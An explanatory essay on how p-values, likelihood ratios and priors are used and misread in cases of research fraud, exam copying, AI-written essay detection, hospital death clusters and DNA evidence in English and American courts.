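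The Dutch National Board for Scientific Integrity (LOWI) decided that the conclusion of manipulation was "unavoidable". Its report, quoted in translation in Retraction Watch's *Förster report cites “unavoidable” conclusion of data manipulation* (2014), inferred Förster's guilt from more than the small probability. LOWI ruled out the research assistants as the source of the pattern because they did not know the hypotheses. It also found that Förster could not account for the raw data or explain convincingly how he had collected them. Univers' *Professors in Amsterdam manipulated data* reports that LOWI thought the variation in the scores was too small for sloppy science to explain.

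An expert for LOWI found that the straight lines disappeared in separate analyses of subgroups such as men and women, and concluded that only deliberate interference with the whole dataset could have produced them. This is weaker evidence against chance than it seems, because we would also expect the subgroups to look ordinary if the lines were a fluke, as a commenter on Retraction Watch pointed out. The finding is more useful against another innocent explanation. Neuroskeptic had wondered whether the lines could arise because many of the tests allowed only whole-number scores, but in that case they should have appeared among men and women separately too.

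Förster denied the accusation. Retraction Watch (2014) published an email in which he also said that Denzler had not done the main work on the study. The university nevertheless asked for the 2012 paper to be retracted.

Klaassen proposed that committees use Bayes' rule in such cases. The committee would choose the prior odds of fabrication, and an expert would supply the likelihood ratio, which Klaassen calls the evidential value. To calculate it, he assumes that people who invent data include too little random variation, and then chooses the form of fabrication that best fits each study. The value can therefore never be below 1, which means that no study can count in a researcher's favour. Klaassen accepts this, and argues that very good science cannot make up for bad science.

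Multiplying the values from several studies, as Klaassen recommends, makes this a serious problem. For Förster's 12 studies, the product is at least 87 million. But Klaassen also lists values for 21 similar studies by other psychologists, which the complaint had used for comparison, and their product is about 4,400. If one person had published all 21, that product would raise a 2% prior probability of fabrication to 99%. A researcher looks guiltier with every study, just as a nurse looks guiltier with every change of ward under Elffers's method. Förster's results were much more unusual than the others, but 87 million greatly overstates the evidence against him.

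Klaassen suggests that a journal should withdraw a paper once fabrication is at least as likely as not, because doubt should count in favour of science rather than the author. That may be a reasonable rule for deciding which papers to trust, but most people would require a much higher standard of proof for ending someone's career.

In 2015 three statistical experts reviewed Förster's other publications for the university. Retraction Watch (2015) reports that they sorted the papers into those with strong, unclear or no statistical evidence of unreliable data. Denzler and another co-author, Nira Liberman, objected that the review relied only on statistics. In *Response to a Report Published by the University of Amsterdam*, Liberman and Denzler (2015) also point out that the review used the same method as the original complaint and a version of Klaassen's method.

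One journal attached a notice of concern to a paper by Jens Förster instead of retracting it. Retraction Watch's *Journal adds concern notice to paper by psychologist Jens Förster* (2017) reports that one reason was a study whose suspiciously straight line did not support Förster's hypothesis. Without that study, the evidence against the paper would no longer have counted as strong. The journal's reasoning was sensible, since someone who invents data to support a theory has little reason to invent results that don't support it.

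Retraction Watch's *University requests 4th retraction for psychologist under fire* reports that journals eventually retracted three of Förster's papers and published expressions of concern about four. The university asked for a fourth retraction after reviewing dissertations he had supervised. By then he had left his next university, in Bochum, to start a private psychology practice.

### How common is fabricated research?

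Daniele Fanelli's 2009 review of surveys found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. Suppose the prior probability that an accused researcher is guilty is 2%, and the likelihood ratio is 1,000, the most that a p-value of 0.001 allows under the 1/p limit. The odds of guilt then rise from 1:49 to 1,000:49, a probability of 95%. For a nurse with a prior of 1 in 2 million, the same likelihood ratio gives a probability of 0.05%.

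The 95% depends on a likelihood ratio that real tests may not achieve. Carlisle's 2020 audit of 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* gives some idea of how well his test works in practice. He found false data in 73 of the trials, or 14%. Of these, 12 had a p-value below 0.01, compared with 13 of the other 453 trials. A p-value that low was therefore about 6 times as common among trials with false data, whereas the 1/p limit for a p-value of 0.01 is 100. Even 6 may be too high, because Carlisle at first looked more closely at trials with low p-values and so was more likely to find their faults.

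The table shows how much the choice matters:

| Prior probability | Likelihood ratio of 1,000 (1/p limit for p = 0.001) | Likelihood ratio of 53 (Sellke and colleagues' limit for p = 0.001) | Likelihood ratio of 6 (Carlisle's audit, p < 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (trials with false data in the audit) | 99% | 90% | 49% |
| 2% (scientists who admit misconduct) | 95% | 52% | 11% |
| 1 in 2 million (killer nurses) | 0.05% | 0.003% | 0.0003% |

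Neither prior for research is ideal. Some scientists will not admit to fraud even in a survey, which makes 2% too low. But the surveys covered whole careers. Someone who once altered data may have published dozens of honest papers, so the probability that a particular paper is fraudulent could be much lower.

The audit counted trials, not people, and its count covers more than fraud because Carlisle included incorrect calculations and impossible values as false data. He placed 43 of the trials, or 8%, in a worse category, "zombie", for trials that false data had fatally flawed, whether through dishonesty or incompetence. He acknowledges that these judgements were his opinion.

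He found false data in 44% of the 153 trials for which he had individual patient records, compared with 2% of the rest. The two groups are not directly comparable, because he first requested records for trials that already looked suspicious, and later for trials from countries that submitted many. But having the records in spreadsheets also made some kinds of fabrication much easier to see, such as blocks of numbers that someone had copied from one group of patients to another. In one case, the authors explained that a medical student had made up the data.

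The p-value test missed most of these problems. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had a p-value above 0.01, so a journal that asked for patient records only when the p-value was below 0.01 would not have caught them.

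## Do accusations of cheating against students rest on the same mistake?

Accusations of cheating can rest on the same mistake. A university that compares every pair of exam papers, or runs every essay through software that detects machine-written text, will flag some honest students by chance. Cheating by students is far more common than murder by nurses, so a flagged student is more likely to be guilty than a flagged nurse. But universities run so many checks that even a very low error rate produces false accusations every year.

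### How a test for copied answers works

If one student copies from another, their answers will match more often than if they had worked independently. Matching right answers prove little, because both students may know the subject, so many statistical tests for copying count only matching wrong answers. The null hypothesis is that the two students worked independently. An examiner estimates how often two such students would pick the same wrong option, then calculates how often chance would produce at least as many matches as the two papers share.

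Suppose two students miss the same 10 questions on a multiple-choice exam, and their wrong answers match on all 10. If two students working independently have a 40% chance of choosing the same wrong option when both miss a question, the p-value is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000.

The p-value depends heavily on the 40% chance of a match. With four wrong options to choose from, random guessing would give 25%, but some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If each of these 10 questions had one very tempting wrong answer and the chance of a match was 70%, the p-value would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

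### Two innocent pairs in every exam

An exam with 200 students has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. If examiners flag every pair with a p-value below 1 in 10,000, they should expect to flag about two pairs even if nobody copied, which is the multiple testing problem again. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, they would need a threshold of about 1 in 398,000.

A seating plan can do more than a stricter threshold. Suppose the 200 students sit in 10 rows of 20, and one pair copied by looking at a neighbour's paper. If the test is certain to catch that pair, the expected numbers are:

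| | Pairs | Innocent pairs flagged | Copying pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 190 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Further apart | 19,710 | 1.97 | 0 |

Without the seating plan, a flagged pair is about 33% likely to have copied. If the two students sat side by side, the probability rises to 98%. If only one exam in ten has a copying pair, the probability is 5% without the seating plan and 84% for students who sat side by side.

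McMaster University in Canada has used this approach. DiSario, Olinsky and colleagues (2009) report in *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Determine the Likelihood of Cheating* that the university ran multiple-choice exams from large lecture halls through software by George Wesolowsky, which corrects for the number of pairs of students compared. Staff then checked where the flagged students had sat.

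Sitting together is weaker evidence of cheating if students chose their own seats. Friends may sit together and also study together, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Tips* warns that studying together can make papers similar. Assigning seats at random largely removes this problem, because friends are then no more likely than strangers to sit next to each other.

The inference also changes if an invigilator reports two students before anyone compares the papers, because the examiner is then testing one pair instead of 19,900. Even if only one such report in ten is right, a match with a p-value of 1 in 10,000 would make copying about 99.9% likely, assuming that copying always produces such a match and that chance is the only alternative. The report has to come before the comparison because an invigilator who already knows about the match may remember the exam differently.

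### Two candidates with the same wrong answers

DiSario and colleagues describe a court case about a 100-question promotion exam taken by 64 candidates. Two candidates each scored 93, and five of their seven wrong answers were the same. An expert for the prosecution testified that candidates without advance information would produce such a match only 14 times in 100,000, and concluded that cheating was practically certain. The expert took both false steps, inferring from a small p-value that the match was not due to chance, and then inferring misconduct.

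One of the paper's authors testified for the defence. The shared mistakes were common, and on one question 62 of the 64 candidates chose the same wrong answer. Based on the whole group's answers, a candidate who got all five questions wrong had about a 28% chance of making the same five mistakes as the defendant.

The prosecution's figure also counted only simulated candidates who scored at least 93. When DiSario and colleagues tried to reproduce the simulation, they gave every simulated candidate the group's average chance of answering each question correctly, so very high scores were extremely rare whether or not the wrong answers matched. The same method made the result of another candidate, whom nobody had accused, look almost impossible too. That candidate scored 91 and shared three wrong answers with one of the accused.

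Some of the defence's figures were less convincing. The defence pointed out that 73% of all 2,016 pairs of candidates shared at least five wrong answers, but most candidates had far more than seven wrong answers to share.

A better objection is that the alleged cheating would not explain the evidence. The two candidates sat apart in a supervised room. Prosecutors said the candidates had known in advance which sections of a professional code the questions came from. That would have helped them find the right answers, but it gave them no reason to choose the same wrong ones. The likelihood ratio could therefore be close to 1, however small the p-value was. The defendant lost, but a higher court vacated the decision on procedural grounds.

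Testing specialists advise against treating the statistic as proof. DiSario and colleagues quote the testing researcher Gregory Cizek, who wrote that statistical methods "do not obviate the need for human judgment" about other possible causes. Caveon, a test-security company, says statistics should be used to assess whether a score is valid, not to "prove" cheating.

### What a flag on an essay means

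Software that looks for machine-written text does not usually report a p-value, but its false positive rate plays the same part as a p-value threshold. Suppose a detector catches 85% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among 10,000 essays, the results depend on how many are machine-written:

| Machine-written essays | Correctly flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are honest | Same share with a 0.1% false positive rate |
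|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,250 | 50 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 850 | 90 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 (1%) | 85 | 99 | 54% | 10% |

A teacher who reads the 1% false positive rate as a 1% chance that a flagged student is honest would be roughly right for the top row but far off for the bottom row.

The error rate matters as much as the base rate. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) gives the example of a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human-written essays and catches 95% of machine-written ones. If 1% of essays are machine-written, about 84% of the essays it flags were written by people.

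### Forty honest essays

A student may submit 40 essays during a degree. If all 40 are honest, each has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

The errors may not be independent, because a student's vocabulary and style carry over from one essay to the next. In an extreme case, 2% of honest students might write in a way that triggers the detector half the time, while the rest never trigger it. The average false positive rate would still be 1%, but each student in that 2% would get about 20 flags. A panel might take 20 flags as proof of guilt, although all 20 would have the same innocent cause.

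Data from admissions essays suggest much less clustering than that. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran detectors on applications to an American master's programme, each with at least five essays. At one sensitive setting, the detector Pangram flagged 2.8% of the essays from 2022, before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT, and at least one essay from 11.9% of applicants. If each applicant had written five essays and the errors had been independent, the second figure would have been 13.2%, so the false flags were only slightly clustered. Errors might cluster differently across forty essays for similar courses.

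Running one essay through several detectors raises the same problem. In a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell describes, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, but they would have all flagged only about 3 at most if their errors had been independent.

### What does "98% AI" measure?

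Schnell lists several things that a score of "98% AI-generated" could mean, including the share of sentences that look machine-written and a classifier's internal score converted into a percentage. If the score is a share of the text, it is not a measure of how certain the result is.

The score is not a p-value either. To get a p-value, someone would have to run the detector on many essays by honest students and count how many scored 98% or higher. The rate could be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, and no one can tell which from the score alone.

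Some detectors do estimate a probability. Isley and colleagues explain that GPTZero estimates how likely a text is to be human, AI-written or mixed, and reports the most likely category. But such an estimate depends on the mix of texts the developers used to calibrate it. Suppose a score of 98% was accurate for a collection in which half the essays were machine-written. The likelihood ratio would be 98/2, or 49. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an essay with this score was machine-written would be 84% in a class where 10% of essays are machine-written, and 33% where 1% are.

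Even a correct probability that software wrote the text would not be the probability that the student cheated, because some courses allow students to use AI.

### How often do current detectors flag honest writing?

Early detectors of machine-written text were poor. According to *Reimagining pharmacology education*, OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 after it caught only 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. It was therefore less than three times as likely to flag machine-written text as human text (a likelihood ratio of less than 3).

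Researchers usually measure false positives on writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when hardly anyone could have used AI. Isley and colleagues did this with their older admissions essays. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of research papers. The research organisation Epoch AI used passages by established writers to test detectors available in June 2026. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers of English.

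| Human-written texts | Detector | Wrongly flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | GPTZero, strict setting | 0.1% to 0.3% | Isley and colleagues |
| Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | Pangram, "AI" verdicts only | 0.1% or less | Isley and colleagues |
| 306 research abstracts, 2013–2015 | GPTZero and Pangram | 0% | Karr and colleagues |
| 495 passages from before 2022 | GPTZero and Pangram | 0% | Epoch AI |
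| 495 passages from before 2022 | Originality.ai | 4% | Epoch AI |
| Non-native manuscripts, 2018–2022 | 13 public detectors | 0% to 100% | Park and colleagues |

The best commercial detectors now wrongly flag very little human writing, but AI detectors differ so much that a panel needs to know which one produced the flag and at what setting. A result of 0%, based on no errors in 495 passages, is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, and perhaps higher here because the passages came from only 99 writers. None of these texts was ordinary coursework.

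Teachers' own impressions are much weaker evidence. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge essays, about half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero had classified 68% the same way, so the officers' suspicion had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

### Do some groups face more false flags?

In Liang and colleagues' 2023 experiment, AI detectors had a false positive rate of 61% for non-native English speakers and 5% for American schoolchildren. Many early detectors flagged text with predictable wording, and people writing in a second language often use a narrower vocabulary.

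Recent results are mixed. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) reported that errors disproportionately affected non-native authors and certain disciplines, but it used only 72 original abstracts.

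Style can affect a detector's result even when the author stays the same. Park and colleagues compared manuscripts before and after human editors polished them. Editing reduced one detector's false positive rate from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 25% to 32%.

Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, found that a detector built for a 2019 language model flagged Reddit posts from autism forums slightly more often than other Reddit posts (1.9% versus 1.5%). They could not confirm who was autistic, and the result may not apply to newer detectors.

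A detector can flag one group more often than another without producing more false positives for that group. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 but 2% of chemistry abstracts. It had flagged none of the older abstracts in any field, so theologians may have used AI more than chemists did.

### When the flag is right but the student may not have cheated

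Karr and colleagues also asked an AI model to improve the prose of existing abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the newer ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The flags were right about the AI wording, but they could not establish whether the ideas were the author's own. Whether such help counts as cheating depends on the rules of the course.

Courts have had to make the same distinction. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reports that the Dutch Council of State cleared one student of fraud even though the student's thesis contained AI hallucinations, false material that a model had invented. Two other students lost their cases.

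Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown received an F after being accused of submitting AI-generated work, then appealed successfully. Neither a flag nor a successful appeal proves whether a student wrote the work unaided.

Other evidence can be more useful than a second detector. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that a Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis that contained fabricated references. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, and a student who had done the reading would be unlikely to invent one.

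### When a flag is strong evidence

When cheating is common and false positives are very rare, most flagged students have broken the rules. The programme that Isley and colleagues studied banned applicants from using AI, yet GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants in 2025. At the same setting, it flagged between 0.5% and 1.4% of applicants from before ChatGPT. Even at the higher of those rates, false positives would account for no more than about 2.5% of the applicants flagged in 2025, assuming that honest applicants' writing has not become more like AI's since ChatGPT's release.

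Institutions can also choose a detector by deciding how many false accusations they will tolerate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes setting a maximum false positive rate and then comparing how much machine-written text each detector misses. Only Pangram met a limit of 0.5% without losing accuracy. But even at a rate of 0.1%, a university that checked 600,000 honest essays a year would wrongly flag about 600.

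Detection is easier in supervised writing tests, where everyone answers the same few questions. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, explains that testers can generate hundreds of AI essays on each question in advance and check candidates' essays for overlaps. They can also record keystrokes, since people composing an essay pause and revise in ways that people copying a finished text do not.

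Students who disguise machine-written text are much harder to catch than those who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged. Epoch AI found that all three detectors it tested caught at least 99% of passages written from a simple prompt. But when Karr and colleagues put AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, GPTZero and Pangram flagged fewer than 4% of them. With a 1% false positive rate, a flag would be less than four times as likely for a student who used such a program as for an honest one.

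## What should experts, courts and committees say instead?

An expert should say how large the effect is, how often innocent people would show the same pattern, and which explanations the calculation compared. A p-value alone leaves most of this out. English courts prefer to tell jurors how many people would match, while many forensic scientists prefer a likelihood ratio. People still disagree about whether anyone should state a probability of guilt.

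### One finding in five forms

An expert could report the nurse's 8 deaths, where 2 were expected, in any of these ways:

| Form | What the expert says | What the judge or committee still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Bare p-value | "If only chance was at work, the probability of 8 or more deaths was 0.0011." | What the number means, how probable the deaths are under other explanations, and the prior |
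| p-value with a warning | The same, plus "This is not the probability that chance explains the deaths." | How probable the deaths are under other explanations, and the prior |
| Count of innocent people | "Of 100,000 innocent nurses, about 110 would have 8 or more deaths by chance." | How many guilty nurses would have as many, and whether other evidence singles out this nurse |
| Likelihood ratio | "Exactly 8 deaths are 162 times as probable with a killer who averages 8 as with chance alone." | The prior, and whether anything else could explain the deaths |
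| Posterior probability | "If 1 nurse in 100,000 is such a killer, and chance is the only alternative, the probability of guilt is 0.16%." | Whether to accept the expert's prior and list of explanations |

A p-value reported on its own is accurate, but listeners easily misread it as the probability of innocence. A warning against this mistake doesn't explain what they should conclude instead.

The count shows clearly that many innocent people fit the evidence. In Thompson and Schumann's experiment, people given a count committed the prosecutor's fallacy much less often, but more of them ignored the evidence altogether. An expert can reduce that risk by counting the guilty too: "About 111 nurses have a record this bad, and one of them is a killer."

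A likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence directly, but the expert has to say what a guilty person's record would look like. Listeners want to know how likely the accused is to be guilty. Only the posterior probability answers that question, but it also depends most on the expert's own assumptions.

### What the Royal Statistical Society recommended

Green and colleagues' 2022 report on hospital deaths recommends that experts explain what a p-value means and avoid drawing fallacious conclusions from it. It also recommends that lawyers avoid questions that lead a witness into the mistake. Judges, it suggests, should consider telling jurors that the evidence would be unlikely if coincidence were the explanation, but that coincidence may still be more likely than the alternatives unless convincing evidence supports one of them.

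Another recommendation is to report the size of the effect alongside the p-value, because in a large sample even a trivial difference can be highly significant. Kaye and Stern cite an age discrimination case against Boeing in which the p-value was 1 in 50,000. The company had hired only about 50 fewer older workers than expected, out of nearly 7,300, and the court ruled that this shortfall was not enough to take the case to trial.

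For the nurse, an expert who followed both recommendations might write:

> We expected 2 deaths and found 8, four times as many. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 7.9 times the ordinary rate. If chance were the only cause of the difference, about 11 in every 10,000 innocent nurses would have 8 or more deaths. That figure is not the probability that chance explains these deaths, and the calculation does not test other explanations, such as sicker patients.

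Green and colleagues also want courts and investigators to use only qualified statisticians as expert witnesses. For investigations of hospital deaths, they ask for doctoral-level training in statistics, experience with medical data and knowledge of past cases. They warn that a doctor or social scientist who has taken a few statistics courses may know how to calculate a p-value but not how to allow for everything that affects it.

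Kaye and Stern are less strict. They think a labour economist, for example, can handle a simple comparison of two proportions. But they describe an Arizona murder trial in which a dentist put the probability of two sets of teeth being identical at about eight in a million. He knew that the figure was "computerized", but he did not know the formula behind it.

The other recommendations mostly concern the investigation:

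- Panels independent of both the suspect and the hospital should guide it.
- Specialists such as pathologists should not know facts about the case that are irrelevant to their task.
- Investigators should identify possible confounders and measure their effects before blaming anyone.
- If an investigation was flawed, the court should hear from independent statisticians.
- Lawyers and statisticians should train together.

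### Has anyone adopted the recommendations?

The recommendations do not bind police or courts, and the Society's statements suggest that progress has been slow. Lucy Letby's first trial began within weeks of the report's publication. According to The Week's *Lucy Letby and the importance of understanding statistics in the NHS*, prosecutors used the duty roster to show the jury that she was "the one common denominator" in the deaths and collapses.

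*The RSS writes to the chair of the Lucy Letby inquiry* reports that in 2023 the Royal Statistical Society asked the Thirlwall Inquiry to examine the use of statistical evidence in medical murder cases. The inquiry did not set out to do so. In 2024 the Society was still planning a meeting on how to put its recommendations into practice.

Sarah Cumbers, chief executive of the Royal Statistical Society, lists several guides for lawyers in an article for the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales. She writes that the Society is still exploring what further guidance or training might look like. The Society's *RSS submission to inquiry on Statutory Inquiries* proposes that the core team of a public inquiry should include a statistician by default.

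### How English courts handled DNA figures

English judges had already dealt with the transposed conditional in DNA cases. At Andrew Deen's rape trial, an expert gave a match probability of 1 in 3 million, then agreed that this was the likelihood that the DNA came from someone other than Deen. In *R v Deen*, at the end of 1993, the Court of Appeal distinguished the probability that an innocent man would match from the probability that a matching man is innocent. It quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial.

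In 1996 the court went further in *R v Doheny and Adams*. It ruled that an expert may say how rare a DNA profile is and roughly how many people in the country would share it. The expert should not give an opinion on how likely the defendant is to have left the trace, or use words that jurors might take for such an opinion.

The court gave the example of a profile shared by one person in a million, which would fit about 26 men in the United Kingdom. If the jury knew nothing else about the defendant, the probability that he was the source would be 1 in 26. Other evidence could make it much higher or lower. The court suggested that trial judges tell jurors roughly how many men could have left the trace, and then ask whether all the evidence makes them sure the defendant left it.

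This is the legal version of counting the innocent people who would match, and it works well when the expected number is at least a few. If a profile is found in one person in a billion, the expected number of other matches in a country of 67 million is about 0.07. Jurors could easily round that down to zero and forget that close relatives are more likely to match than strangers.

### Why English jurors do not get Bayes' rule

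The rulings on Bayes' rule are named after a different defendant, Denis Adams. His DNA matched a sample from a rape, and the prosecution put the match probability at 1 in 200 million. The defence argued that 1 in 20 million or even 1 in 2 million was more appropriate. All the other evidence favoured Adams. The victim had described a man in his twenties, but Adams was 37 and she thought he looked about 40. She did not pick him out at an identity parade, and his girlfriend said he had spent the night with her.

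The statistician Peter Donnelly explained to the jury how Bayes' rule could combine the DNA with the rest of the evidence. Suppose that 200,000 men could have committed the crime, that the victim's failure to identify Adams was 9 times as probable if he was innocent, and that his alibi was twice as probable if he was innocent. Before the DNA evidence, the odds of guilt are then about 1 to 3.6 million. The DNA has this effect:

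| Match probability | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 million | 56 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 in 20 million | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 1 in 2 million | 0.56 to 1 | 36% |

All three match probabilities sound overwhelming on their own. With these assumptions, only the smallest would give most people enough certainty to convict.

The jury convicted Adams. In 1996 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not told jurors what to do if they did not want to use Bayes' rule. At the retrial, experts from both sides produced a questionnaire. One question was how likely the victim would be to say that Adams looked nothing like her attacker if he was the attacker, and how likely if he was not. Jurors could write in their own numbers and combine them with a formula.

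The second jury also convicted, and Adams lost his second appeal in 1997. The court strongly criticised the use of Bayes' rule with jurors. It thought jurors should weigh the evidence together using common sense, without putting a number on each piece.

The judges' practical worry was reasonable, because jurors would have had to invent most of the numbers. But jurors who rely on common sense still have to weigh a tiny match probability against an alibi, and they may give either one far too much weight. The formula would also have been misleading if the jurors had left out an important explanation. Adams had a half-brother in his twenties whose DNA nobody tested, and a half-brother is much more likely to match than a stranger.

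### What American courts allow

The US Supreme Court considered the mistake in *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010). At Troy Brown's rape trial in Nevada, a DNA analyst gave a random match probability of 1 in 3 million. As Kaye and Stern explain, she then turned this into a 0.000033% probability that Brown was not the source. The Supreme Court recognised this as the prosecutor's fallacy but ruled against Brown. The legal question was whether a reasonable jury could have convicted on all the evidence, and a correctly stated DNA match was still strong evidence.

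Judges kept making the same mistake about p-values after the ruling. In another case that year, *Berghuis v. Smith*, the Supreme Court wrote that a statistical test of jury selection is meant to determine the probability that a disparity is "attributable to random chance". In 2014 a federal appeals court wrote that a p-value of 0.068 meant there was only a 6.8% probability that a correlation was due to chance.

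Kaye and Stern list both as errors in the current handbook for American judges, the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition*, dated 31 December 2025.

American courts give DNA experts more freedom than *Doheny* does. *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (Kaye, 2025) cites a Maryland ruling that allowed a report to name the defendant as the source of a sample, "in the absence of an identical twin", without statistics. Such a statement treats a high posterior probability as certainty. Kaye points out that whether the probability of another match is small enough to ignore is a personal or policy judgement, not an objective fact.

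Federal judges in the United States can also keep weak statistics from the jury. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, they must check that expert testimony rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Green and colleagues suggest that a judge could use this rule to exclude evidence of a cluster of deaths if investigators ignored other causes and linked the deaths to the defendant in a biased way.

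### Who should choose the prior?

Both sides in the dispute over priors accept that calculating a probability of guilt requires one. They disagree about who should choose it and what it should be based on.

One side says that it is not the expert's job to decide whether the accused is guilty. University of Dundee's *Probabilities for propositions*, a guide to forensic statistics, explains that expert witnesses in the UK generally comment on how probable the evidence is under each side's account, and the judge or jury decides which account is true. An expert who gave a probability of guilt would have to judge the alibi, the witnesses and the rest of the evidence. Kaye and Stern add that such probabilities are necessarily subjective. American courts have rarely heard them except in parentage cases and from software that interprets mixed DNA samples.

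Someone still has to take the prior into account. In England the expert may not state a probability of guilt in a DNA case, and after *Adams* courts are unlikely to give jurors a formula for working one out. Jurors therefore weigh the prior in private, if they think of it at all, even though it can determine whether a likelihood ratio of 162 leads to near-certain guilt or near-certain innocence.

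A second objection is that any prior above zero conflicts with the presumption of innocence. The American legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued in 1971 that asking jurors to estimate the probability of guilt at the start of a trial would encourage them to count the accusation against the defendant. Green and colleagues propose a prior that avoids this because it treats the accused like any other potential suspect and gives the accusation no weight.

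The objection to judging people by their group remains. In a 2011 civil case, Baroness Hale of the UK Supreme Court imagined a town with twice as many blue taxis as yellow ones. If a taxi runs someone over, it is more likely to be blue, but she said that this does not prove a blue one was responsible. The numbers alone would put the probability at two-thirds, above the 50% that a civil claim nominally requires.

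A prior based on the group usually helps an accused nurse, because killers are so rare, but it can hurt an accused student. The essay detector in the earlier example has a likelihood ratio of 85. If 1% of the essays in a class are machine-written, a flagged essay has a 46% chance of being machine-written. If half are, the chance is 99%. An honest student whose essay was flagged would look far guiltier in the second class because of what other students had done.

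Norman Fenton, David Lagnado and others have developed one proposed answer, the opportunity prior. It starts from the number of people who could have committed the crime, given where the accused is known to have been. If 30 people were close enough, each has a prior probability of guilt of 1 in 30. This prior relies on evidence about the particular case rather than on how often people of a certain type commit crimes.

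An opportunity prior suits a robbery better than a cluster of hospital deaths, where there may have been no crime. Suppose 30 nurses had access to the patients, and there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that one of them was a killer. The prior for each nurse would be 1 in 300,000, not 1 in 30. The 1 in 10,000 would still have to come from a base rate.

Another answer is to show the result for a range of priors and let the judge or committee choose. For the nurse, if the only explanations are chance and a killer who averages 8 deaths, the likelihood ratio of 162 gives:

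| Probability of guilt before considering the deaths | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 million | 0.008% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 62% |
| 1 in 10 | 94.7% |

An expert can also work backwards and say, "To be 95% sure of guilt after hearing about the deaths, you would need to have been at least 10.5% sure from the other evidence." The court then knows how much other evidence it needs, and the expert doesn't have to say how much there is. This is probably the most useful way to make the prior explicit, although the court must not count suspicions that arose from the deaths as other evidence.

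### Are likelihood ratios easier to understand?

Likelihood ratios don't require choosing a prior, but people misread them too. Most of the Dutch judges and defence lawyers in de Keijser and colleagues' study transposed a likelihood ratio that an expert had expressed in words.

In 2015 William Thompson and the psychologist Eryn Newman tested the different forms on 541 people recruited online. They judged a case with either a DNA match or a shoeprint match, and an expert described the strength of the match as a random match probability, a likelihood ratio or a verbal phrase. Stronger DNA evidence led to more guilty verdicts whichever form the expert used, but stronger shoeprint evidence did so only when the expert gave a random match probability. Transposed conditionals and the defense attorney's fallacy were both common.

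Describing a likelihood ratio in words can also mislead jurors. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* describes the wording that a European network of forensic laboratories recommends for ratios of different sizes. A ratio of 50 is "moderate" support, 500 is "moderately strong" and 5,000 is "strong". The nurse's ratio of 162 falls in the "moderately strong" band. A juror who heard that the deaths gave moderately strong support for murder would probably not guess that the probability of guilt could be 0.16%.

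In the 2025 paper, the statistician Maria Cuellar points out that anyone who treats a likelihood ratio as the odds of guilt has assumed prior odds of 1 to 1. To repair such testimony, she proposes that experts report the ratio and explain that the judge or jury must combine it with the prior odds. If experts had to guess any of the numbers, they should also show how the result changes with different guesses.

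Cuellar's example comes from a real murder case with altered details. The victim's jacket was missing a zipper pull tab, and police found a matching tab in the defendant's backyard. A store had ordered 5 million zippers of this kind. Nobody knew how many other tabs were in the state, so she guesses 500 million. Since 5 million / 505 million is 0.0099, a tab from somewhere else would match about 1% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 101.

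If the tab could equally well have been any tab in the state, the prior odds that it came from the victim's jacket were 1 to 505 million. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 101 gives odds of about 1 to 5 million. A prosecutor might ignore the prior odds and wrongly conclude that the tab was 101 times more likely to have come from the jacket than from anywhere else.

Cuellar then varies the guess about how many other tabs there are. If there were a trillion, the likelihood ratio would rise to about 200,000, but the prior odds would fall by the same factor and the final odds would still be 1 to 5 million. The guess doesn't affect the final odds, which depend only on how many tabs match. In this case it would be simpler to tell the jury that about 5 million other tabs would match equally well.

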